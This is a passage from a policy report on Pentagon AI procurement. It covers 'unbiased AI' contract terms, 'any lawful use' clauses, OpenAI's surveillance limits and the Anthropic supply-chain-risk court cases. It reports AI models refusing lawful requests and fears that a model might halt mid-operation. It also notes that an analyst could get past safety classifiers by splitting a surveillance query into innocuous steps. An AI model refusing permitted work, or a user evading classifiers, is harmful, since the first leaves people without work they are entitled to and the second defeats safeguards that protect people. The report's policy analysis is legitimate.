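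The point about the base is sound, and any sensible test plan takes it into account. A tool that fails 2 percent of the time may be far better than the equipment troops have now. This argument works best for defensive systems that shoot at drones and missiles, where a failure often leaves the troops no worse off than before. It is weaker for a tool that picks targets on the ground, where a failure can mean an attack on the wrong people. The strategy's ranking of risks does not distinguish between these uses.

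Testing also does not always add time overall. Faults are usually cheaper to fix before production starts. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's test policies and treated better testing as a way to get weapons to troops sooner. A requirement for early tests with real users could therefore satisfy both camps, if the department has the staff to run them.

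A department memo on counter-drone systems is an example of faster approval. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and reuse relevant test data, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. They may grant temporary approval when tests show that the risk is low or manageable. The services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

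Reusing data this way is statistically reasonable, because 299 clean trials are still good evidence if nothing relevant has changed. Deciding what counts as a relevant change is harder, and the memo's rules make it easier to approve a system than to refuse it, even for an official who doubts that daytime trials justify use at night. An official who refuses a request must give written reasons and send them to a task force, and if an official takes more than 30 days, the applicant notifies the Secretary's office.

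## Contract terms on model behaviour and permitted use

The Pentagon's most complete requirement on how an AI model behaves concerns the accuracy and political neutrality of its answers. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads the department's contracting policy office, sent purchasing officials guidance on "unbiased AI" with ready-made contract language that gives suppliers new duties. In January, Hegseth had ordered officials to add a term that instead frees the military from suppliers' limits, letting it use a model for any lawful purpose.

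### The October guidance on "unbiased AI"

The guidance carries out Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means the model does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers also may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

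The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the memo that turned the order into instructions for agencies, leaves that example out. Russell Vought directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and his memo is usually cited as M-26-04. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Pentagon's guidance came more than seven months after that deadline. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

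Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes three templates attached to the guidance:

- a memo in which the office that needs the model selects the information it wants from the supplier
- text for the solicitation, telling bidders which documents to submit
- contract language for the statement of work, which describes what the supplier must deliver

Tenaglia calls compliance mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. This flexibility means officials could apply the broad language unevenly and deter smaller firms that are new to defence, according to Lyskawa (2026) in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*.

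Most of the supplier's work is disclosure. M-26-04 divides the documents into a minimum set and extra material that an agency may request if the planned use calls for it:

| Document or information | When agencies request it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Always | Uses that the developer forbids |
| Model, system or data card | Always | Training, known risks and test scores |
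| User guides and a way to report bad answers | Always | How users can avoid or flag problems |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) and content filters | If needed | Rules the developer added for disputed topics |
| Results and methods of bias tests | If needed | Whether the model treats political views alike |
| Changes made to satisfy another government's rules | If needed | Effects of, for example, European law |
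| Changes made by a reseller | If needed | Differences from the developer's own version |

Where possible, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that M-26-04 doesn't ban any particular model.

The Pentagon's guidance also gives contractors 15 business days to respond when officials send written notice of an apparent violation, according to MeriTalk. Suppose a chatbot summarises one senator's speech but refuses to summarise her opponent's. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so the contractor would need to repeat both requests many times to check whether the refusal was a fluke. If it was not, the contractor might change the system prompt. A reseller that cannot change the model would need the developer's help within the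 same three weeks.

The department treats compliance as a material term, meaning one that affects the supplier's eligibility and payment. If the supplier refuses to correct a violation, officials can cite the term to terminate the contract for default. Calling the term material may also help the government in a case under the False Claims Act, the law behind the cybersecurity settlements, because the Act covers only falsehoods that are material to payment.

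MeriTalk reports that the guidance extends to subcontractors that help provide the AI. The ban on passing FAR and DFARS clauses to commercial subcontractors may not apply, because the template is text for a statement of work, not a numbered clause. But Section 1824 of the 2026 defence act could still restrict what the department can require a contractor to pass on. Vought acknowledged that when an agency buys through a reseller, the information it gets depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

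### The exemption for national security systems

OMB's memo M-26-04 does not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there as far as practicable. These systems include weapons and classified networks, but not routine administrative software. The memo's mandatory terms therefore cover a chatbot that drafts job advertisements for the Army, but not a model that helps choose targets on a classified network.

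Press accounts of the October guidance do not make clear whether the Pentagon went further than OMB. The Vanguard USA, a news site, notes that DefenseScoop's report leaves the question open. Either way, officials must decide which category a system belongs to before they know whether the terms are compulsory. For its own purchases under M-26-04, the Department of Energy (2026) refers contracting officers to a federal technical guide on identifying national security systems.

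Vought justifies the exemption by saying that other policies, such as Directive 3000.09, govern these systems. Some of those policies are changing. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to write a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems and rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

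### Can a buyer test for truth and neutrality?

A buyer can test parts of both principles. For truth-seeking, the supplier of the aircraft maintenance tool could ask it 1,000 questions, 900 with answers in the records and 100 about inspections that nobody recorded. Suppose the tool answers 880 of the 900 correctly and reports that it cannot find a record for 70 of the 100, but makes up answers for the other 30. It scores 95 percent overall but fails on 30 percent of the questions where the record is missing, which is when a mechanic most needs a truthful answer. M-26-04 lets agencies ask for separate scores on straightforward and ambiguous questions, which would expose this weakness.

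M-26-04 suggests testing neutrality with pairs of prompts on political topics. A supplier might write 400 pairs, each asking for the best case for and against a policy, and find that the model treats both sides alike in 360 pairs and helps one side more in the other 40. If the model has no overall lean, each of those 40 pairs is like a coin toss. A split of 22 to 18 would be unremarkable, but a split at least as uneven as 29 to 11 would occur by chance only about 0.6 percent of the time, so it would be good evidence of a lean.

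The results of this test depend heavily on which pairs of requests are used. If one pair consists of a request for evidence that vaccines cause autism and a request for evidence that they do not, a truthful model has to treat the two differently. A grader who counts that as bias would penalise the model for following the truth-seeking principle.

The rule for developers covers only judgments that they *intentionally* encode. Testing a model's answers also cannot establish intent, because a model can pick up a political lean from its training data without anyone wanting it to. The system prompt and training records are better evidence of intent. As the principle is worded, a developer could even write a partisan instruction into the system prompt and comply by showing it to users.

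M-26-04 sets no pass mark, so an official has to decide whether a 29-to-11 split is a violation. It also lets suppliers submit their own evaluations, which Merve Hickok criticises in Lawfare. A supplier that writes its own prompts can avoid topics its model handles badly. The department could reduce this problem by testing each model on prompts the supplier has not seen, but it would need staff to write the prompts and grade the answers.

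The January AI strategy raises the same difficulty for military work, because Hegseth gave the department's AI office 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary purchasing criterion. *Governance as a “Blocker”* objects that the strategy does not define the term. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targeting priorities. A supplier could check a model's forecasts against later events, but that would take months, and later events would not show which target should have been given priority.

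Truth-seeking is an AI safety requirement in this report's sense when it stops a tool from reporting an inspection that never happened. Neutrality can serve safety too, since a slanted intelligence summary could mislead a commander. But for a tool that summarises cyberattacks, an example given in M-26-04, truth-seeking probably matters more than neutrality. Much of what the neutrality rule would catch, such as bias on tax policy, has little to do with preventing harm from military AI.

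### The order for "any lawful use"

Hegseth signed the Department of War (2026) AI strategy on 9 January 2026 and ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. The deadline passed on 8 July, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a standard clause. By May, however, OpenAI and SpaceX had already made initial agreements that let the military use their tools for lawful purposes, according to *ΗΠΑ* (2026), an account of a Wall Street Journal report in the Greek newspaper Το Βήμα.

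The "any lawful use" term removes the supplier's limits, leaving only those set by law and the department's own policy. Unlike an AI safety requirement, it adds no duty or limit. *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the term shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government, which would need enough skilled staff to catch dangerous uses that the supplier previously prohibited.

The Constitution, surveillance statutes and the law of armed conflict still apply to the military whatever its contracts contain. However, Rozenshtein points out that Congress wrote the surveillance laws long before AI could monitor millions of people at once, so "lawful" now permits much more than it used to. Department policy is also easier to change than a statute, and some of it, such as the responsible-AI tenets, is only advisory.

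The strategy also calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, because a model that refuses a lawful request limits the military in the same way as a written ban. The OMB rules require suppliers to hand over their acceptable use policy, and an official could then count its restrictions against them.

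### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI says it has accepted "any lawful use" while keeping limits of its own. In national security principles published on 8 July 2026, it stated that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or "high-stakes automated decisions". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses and sees its role as helping to inform those decisions.

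The contract language OpenAI disclosed earlier in the year is less absolute. It permits any lawful use and refers to existing surveillance law, intelligence oversight rules and the department's policy on autonomous weapons. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment by 2 March. The new wording begins "consistent with applicable laws" and bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that defence intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. The two sides may have strengthened the wording before July, but OpenAI has not published the full contract.

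To see why the wording matters, suppose a Pentagon office has bought phone location records covering a million Americans and wants a model to work out who attends political meetings. Its lawyers conclude that the search is legal.

A contract that bans mass domestic surveillance outright would forbid such a search even if lawyers are right that the law allows it. The ban goes further than existing law, and if the government runs the search anyway, the supplier can object that it has broken the agreement.

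If the contract bans only surveillance that existing law forbids, the lawyers' opinion settles the matter for the time being. The supplier can disagree, but it would have to argue about the law, not just about what the military did. The word "intentionally" leaves more room for dispute. An analyst who searches the records for foreign spies might also produce a list of Americans at political meetings, then argue that doing so was unintentional.

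A technical safeguard works differently because the supplier's software can block the request before the model answers. OpenAI says it provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, where it can run and update classifiers (programs that detect forbidden requests). It also involves staff with security clearances. A classifier can stop the search without a legal dispute, but an analyst might get past it by splitting the search into steps that look harmless. The classifier might also block an urgent and legitimate request, such as a search for a kidnapped soldier.

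Tillipman points out that the published terms leave a conflict unresolved. If OpenAI's software blocks a lawful search, the Pentagon can claim that "any lawful use" entitles it to an answer, and OpenAI can reply that the agreement lets it run its safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped the government would want the best models "even if our safety stack annoys them". That hope depends on OpenAI's bargaining power, which would weaken if a competitor offered a better model without the safeguards.

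A contract that refers to existing law can préserve that law's limits even if the law later changes. OpenAI says that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". If the Pentagon loosened Directive 3000.09, the older version might still limit its use of OpenAI's models. Whether it would depends on the unpublished parts of the contract, including any terms on how the parties can change it.

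### Who should decide which uses are acceptable

Supporters of the "any lawful use" term defend it on grounds of democratic accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but not a company's chief executive. Rozenshtein criticises the Pentagon's tactics but accepts much of this argument. He notes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions the aircraft could fly.

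Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, describes in iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* how he found dozens of restrictions in AI contracts that covered commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. One apparently ruled out planning an operation that might lead to explosions. If an operator broke the terms, Michael said, the model could theoretically "just stop in the middle of an operation". He didn't name the supplier or say that a model had ever stopped this way, but a commander could reasonably refuse to rely on a tool that might shut down during a rescue.

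The limits a company sets also reflect the politics of whoever runs it. Rozenshtein imagines a future president who wants to stop using xAI because it refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. In that case, people who welcome Anthropic's limits might prefer the government to make the final decision.

Developers can answer that they know their models' weaknesses better than their customers do. If an aircraft maker finds that a wing may crack above a certain speed, the air force should want the maker to set a speed limit. Similarly, a developer whose model confuses ambulances with troop carriers has good reason to refuse to let it choose targets. Companies may also decline work they consider wrong. Rozenshtein accepts that right, provided they are prepared to lose the business.

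A developer's technical expertise gives it a stronger case for limiting autonomous weapons than for limiting surveillance. A model may be very good at tracking people, in which case the developer's objection to surveillance is moral and its technical knowledge gives it no special authority.

Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set the rules. It could specify which AI systems the military may buy and under what conditions, what companies must build into them, and what the public learns about their use. A statute would apply to every supplier and remain in force after a change of president. It could also settle moral disagreements that engineers and contracting officers have no special claim to decide. Castro similarly proposes that Congress set the legal boundaries and the Pentagon write a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability.

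This is the best answer to who has the authority to decide. It is less useful to an official who has to sign a contract this month, because Congress was still negotiating its defence bill for fiscal year 2027 in late November 2026. Congress might also choose looser rules than a cautious developer would.

### Is regulation by contract good enough?

Tillipman thinks contracts are a poor substitute for such laws because the rules come from private negotiations, bind only the parties who sign them, and can change without public debate. OpenAI's surveillance term is an example, since Altman announced the changes in a social media post.

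Tillipman's most serious objection is that these terms are hard for suppliers to enforce. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and seek compensation later. An other transaction agreement may lack even that procedure, because the parties have to write their own. Termination also comes too late to prevent the disputed use, and the military may resist losing a tool it relies on. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude running until it had a replacement.

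Contracts can act before legislation exists. OpenAI and the Pentagon added the surveillance wording within days. GSA's first draft of an AI clause, published in March 2026, would have barred models from refusing requests on the basis of a supplier's discretionary policies, so companies had good reason to push for changes. GSA revised the clause twice and issued the final version on 28 September. It applies to solicitations issued from 19 October, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). Few statutes on a new technology pass this quickly. Speed can also work against safety, since Hegseth gave his officials only six months to remove suppliers' limits across the department.

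Tillipman's objection about enforcement is weaker for duties that fall on the supplier. If a contract requires a truthful model, the government can demand documents, send a notice, withhold payment or terminate the contract. But the supplier has to enforce any limit on what the military may do, often without being able to see how the military uses the model. The people the limit protects, such as the Americans in the phone records, did not sign the contract and may never learn of a breach.

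The parties could fix some of these problems by publishing the terms, defining "domestic surveillance", and letting an inspector general check records of the model's use. But one company's contract cannot stop the Pentagon from signing a looser agreement with another. Altman told his staff that he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon "whatever you want".

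## Excluding a supplier, and the legal limits on doing so

The Pentagon can respond to a supplier's refusal by buying from a competitor, cutting the supplier off from all federal work, or stopping other companies from using the supplier's product in theirs. In 2026 it took the last of these steps against Anthropic under two laws, and the courts struck down one exclusion and upheld the other.

### Five ways to drop a supplier

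| Sanction | What the supplier loses | What limits officials |
|---|---|---|
| Not awarding a contract | One sale | Ordinary purchasing rules |
| Not renewing a contract | Future work under it | Very little, since renewal is usually the government's choice |
| Terminating a contract | The rest of the work | A chance to fix the breach, or a payment settlement if there was no breach |
| Debarring the company | New contracts across the federal government, and many subcontracts | Advance notice and a chance to respond |
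| Excluding its product from other firms' defence work | Sales to defence contractors for that work, as well as to the department | A finding of supply-chain risk |

The order is suited to use against a company that sells mainly to other businesses. Debarment would probably do more harm to a firm that sells only to federal agencies, because it applies to all of them.

Debarment also prevents contractors from signing subcontracts above $45,000 with the debarred firm unless they have a compelling reason, according to a regulation quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the regulation exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, so if the government had debarred Anthropic, contractors could presumably have kept buying ordinary Claude subscriptions. Excluding the product itself prevents such purchases.

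Congress can exclude a product by statute, as it did when it banned DeepSeek from work on Pentagon contracts in Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act. Under the ban, officials do not have to find a fault in a particular DeepSeek model or prove that the company means harm. The ban is a crude safety requirement because it depends on who made the model, so adding safeguards would not by itself lift it.

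No such statute names Anthropic, an American company, so Hegseth had to rely on general powers that require a finding about the supplier.

### How the dispute unfolded

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the terms, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. The department knew about the limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

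In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. In emails to Michael, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

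At their meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth threatened Amodei with a designation or use of the Defense Production Act, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo only afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed designations under two statutes on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract draft and wrote that they were "very close".

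In a memo on 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, by 1 September, and to write the restriction into current and future contracts. A legal analysis on Mondaq gives the removal deadline as 30 September.

The department then asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. According to Mondaq's analysis, contractors have no duty to certify or remove anything until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Even then, the standard clause covers only what a company supplies or uses in performing the contract. The firm that builds the aircraft maintenance tool would be in breach if it used Claude to write the tool's code. Its accountants could probably keep using Claude for payroll, but the firm should be ready to show that this use is separate from its work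 on the contract.

As of 19 October, the department had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department had also suggested that contractors must keep Claude off some systems even when they do not use it for contract work, which Steptoe thinks may exceed the department's powers.

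### "An adversary" and "any person"

Hegseth used two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense | Executive agencies, including the Pentagon |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
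| Where a supplier can challenge it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Congress enacted the provision that became Section 3252 after a Senate committee warned in 2010 that global technology supply chains left the Pentagon open to attack. Section 3252 covers only national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018 gives a supplier 60 days after receiving notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

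Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the Section 3252 designation on 26 March, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could meanwhile work for other agencies but not on Pentagon contracts.

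### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin ruled in August that Section 3252 is aimed at hidden acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. Michael's memo had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it cannot do this, because a deployed model does not change, Anthropic cannot access it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it.

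The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael had declared that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the danger of a tampered update. Lin replied that many suppliers of defence software could put something harmful into an update. She said Anthropic differed from them in having asked questions and argued in public, and she did not accept that this made it a potential adversary.

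Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps the law requires. He had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not explain this. The department's own rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it.

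One of her arguments seems weaker. She pointed out that the department could have removed Claude through ordinary purchasing decisions, and that the debarment rules already deal with risky subcontractors. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf items, so the government had some reason to want a stronger power over what its contractors use, although Michael's memo did not give that reason.

Lin also overturned Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. Anthropic obtained a permanent injunction, but the ruling leaves the department free to stop buying from the company. Lin rejected some of Anthropic's claims, including its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers when he told agencies to stop using its products.

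### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. It held that FASCSA is broader than Section 3252 and lets the department exclude a supplier that has no hostile intent. It did not dispute Lin's reading of Section 3252.

Anthropic had argued that "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so that only hostile manipulation counts. The wording could support either side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the other acts need not be malicious. But it would be odd to describe a supplier's published terms of use as a kind of manipulation comparable to sabotage.

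The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in an operation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. But according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could supply updates.

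The evidence looks thinner in Lin's order. It describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and says Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. It also describes an Anthropic executive who questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a software supplier. This may be the episode the majority had in mind. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the department he had no objection to it. However, the majority needed only a reasonable fear that Claude would fail to do what the military asked, not proof that Anthropic would interfere.

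The courts also disagreed about the lack of warning. FASCSA normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion takes effect, and the department gave neither. The majority called this harmless because Anthropic responded later without changing Hegseth's mind, and it noted that war with Iran began within days. Lin had ruled that the lack of warning violated Anthropic's constitutional right to due process. She thought the company could easily have corrected the department's misunderstanding of how Claude works if anyone had asked.

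Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as Section 3252, so in her view Hegseth had used it unlawfully. At the May hearing she called his decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

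The contract terms better explain why the department excluded Claude and kept ChatGPT and Grok. Unpredictability cannot explain it, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other black-box models. It therefore matters whether a supplier's terms can amount to "manipulation".

### Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for speaking out?

Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's public statements and that the government had taken action against the company, but they disagreed about whether the statements caused the action. The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" and concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin found that the statements were a substantial motive, so the government had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. She ruled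 that the government had not proved this.

Michael's memo supports both conclusions. It says the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The ultimatum favours the D.C. Circuit's conclusion, because Hegseth made the designation depend on the contract term and threatened it two days before Amodei's public refusal. But by then newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks, and Amodei had already published an essay on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

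Other evidence favours Lin. The limits had been in place for two years before anyone called them a security risk. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and attacked its ideology. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting the term would not have removed the supposed risk, so it is harder to believe that the refusal alone caused the exclusion.

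Even the D.C. Circuit's version offers a developer little protection. A developer that criticises a contract term will usually have refused it too, so the department can say it acted because of the refusal.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly fears that a model may stop cooperating in the middle of an operation and get people killed, a concern Michael also raised about AI contracts in general. He stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Commanders would not want to have to request an exception during an attack.

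The Pentagon also denies wanting to do what Anthropic forbids. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this account, the Pentagon objects to a private company setting the limits.

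The argument extends to contractors, because a company that builds Claude into a weapon also brings in Anthropic's terms. Freedom Bunker quotes Michael saying on television in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. If the companies that support the department cannot use Claude for such work, he said, "they're a risk to our supply chain". The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record. He may have meant Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter than the ones it gave the department.

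### Anthropic's case

Anthropic answers that it told the government openly what it would not allow, whereas a saboteur would have accepted the contract and secretly tampered with the model. Anthropic could not switch Claude off and had offered to help the department replace it. The department could have bought another model. Anthropic argues that Hegseth instead used a law against sabotage to punish the company for its refusal.

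Anthropic also argues that if the Pentagon believed the company might poison its software, it was strange to pursue a new contract the day after the designation and to keep using Claude in the war with Iran. The D.C. Circuit's majority was not persuaded, and considered the government's continued work with Anthropic limited. A military that distrusts a supplier may still have to use its product until a replacement is ready, but this does not explain Michael's email about a new deal.

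The Pentagon has a good argument for not buying Claude and for keeping it out of weapons that other companies build. But the exclusion also covers a contractor that uses Claude to translate a maintenance manual, where the argument is much weaker because a refusal by Claude would delay the work by an afternoon at most.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's decision. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal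 questions (Foretek, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Full-court rehearings are rare, but lawyers give Anthropic a better chance than most of getting one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer cites the dissent, the conflict with the California court and the importance of the questions. Morse (2026) thinks the D.C. Circuit will probably rehear the case, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

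For now both rulings apply. National Law Review advises defence contractors to treat the FASCSA exclusion as an active requirement.

### What the ruling means for safeguards

On Mondaq's reading of the ruling, "manipulation" can include ordinary training, safety guardrails and limits on use if they might deny the government a function it wants. A developer that keeps a safeguard the Pentagon opposes therefore risks losing sales to defence contractors as well as its own Pentagon contract.

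Trade associations told Lin that their members feared they too could be excluded without any prior findings or process. This fear supports Castro's warning that some companies will weaken safeguards to stay eligible.

The ruling does not make every safeguard dangerous for a supplier to keep, because the department would have difficulty calling a safeguard a risk after asking for it or accepting it in a contract. OpenAI's cloud-based classifiers, for example, give it more control over a model in use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If the ability to influence a model is enough for a designation, OpenAI's arrangement seems to qualify more easily than Anthropic's. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms, so it may never seek a designation, but OpenAI would be vulnerable to one if their relationship worsened.

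A cautious developer should therefore get its safeguards into the signed agreement, describe in advance what the model will refuse to do, and let the military test the model. The department would then find it harder to claim that a refusal had surprised it.

### Could too few safeguards also justify an exclusion?

No court has decided whether the Pentagon could exclude a developer for having too few safeguards, so what follows is inference from the wording of the laws and the accounts of the two rulings.

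The department could probably exclude a developer whose security is poor. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, which includes outsiders. Suppose a developer leaves its model weights on a badly protected server, where a foreign intelligence service could alter them. The department could identify the intelligence service as the potential saboteur without accusing the developer of anything. It might not need the D.C. Circuit's broad reading, because the intelligence service is both malicious and an "adversary". An exclusion on this ground could therefore survive under Section 3252 and under Henderson's reading of FASCSA.

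Careless testing is a harder case. If the maintenance tool makes up inspections because its developer never tested for this, nobody has manipulated it in the ordinary sense. But the majority accepted that a developer influences a model by training it, and that an unreliable model can be a security risk even when nobody meant harm. The department could therefore argue that poor training had disrupted the tool's function. It would still have to show why a milder measure, such as requiring more tests, would not be enough.

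The argument fails for a developer that merely places no limits on use. A model that will help with mass surveillance does everything the government asks, so the government loses no function from the lack of a limit. An official who wanted suppliers to forbid such uses would have to make that a condition of the contract.

Other executive agencies and later administrations can also use FASCSA, and they may want models to behave differently. One defence secretary could exclude a developer because its model refuses too many requests, and a successor could try to exclude a competitor for refusing too few. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could probably still exclude developers whose weak security gives an enemy access, but it could no longer use FASCSA against a developer merely for keeping a safeguard.

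## When suppliers carry defence rules into civilian products

A developer that accepts a Pentagon requirement can change the model it sells to everybody, or build a separate version for the military and leave the civilian model unchanged. The first choice produces spillover, a change in civilian products caused by a rule that legally applies only to defence work.

### One product or two

The developer pays to meet the requirement for the military in either case, so that cost doesn't affect the decision. It keeps one product if:

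**A < S**

A is the yearly cost of applying the rule to civilian sales as well. It includes profit lost from customers who leave because of the change, minus any extra profit from customers who like it. S is the yearly cost of building and maintaining a second version, minus whatever the military pays towards it.

Suppose a developer spends $4 billion a year on computing for its civilian customers. The military wants a second program to check every answer for signs of tampering, which adds 0.5 percent to computing costs. Running the check for civilians would cost $20 million a year, and a separate military version would cost $25 million. So the developer keeps one product, and its civilian customers get the check too. If the check adds 0.7 percent instead, running it for civilians would cost $28 million a year, and the developer builds the separate version.

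Customers' payments can also reverse the choice. If banks would pay an extra $10 million a year for checked answers, A falls from $28 million to $18 million and a single product is cheaper again. But if the check adds only 0.5 percent and the military pays $10 million towards its own version, S falls to $15 million and the developer splits the product. A defence department that pays generously for special versions therefore makes spillover less likely.

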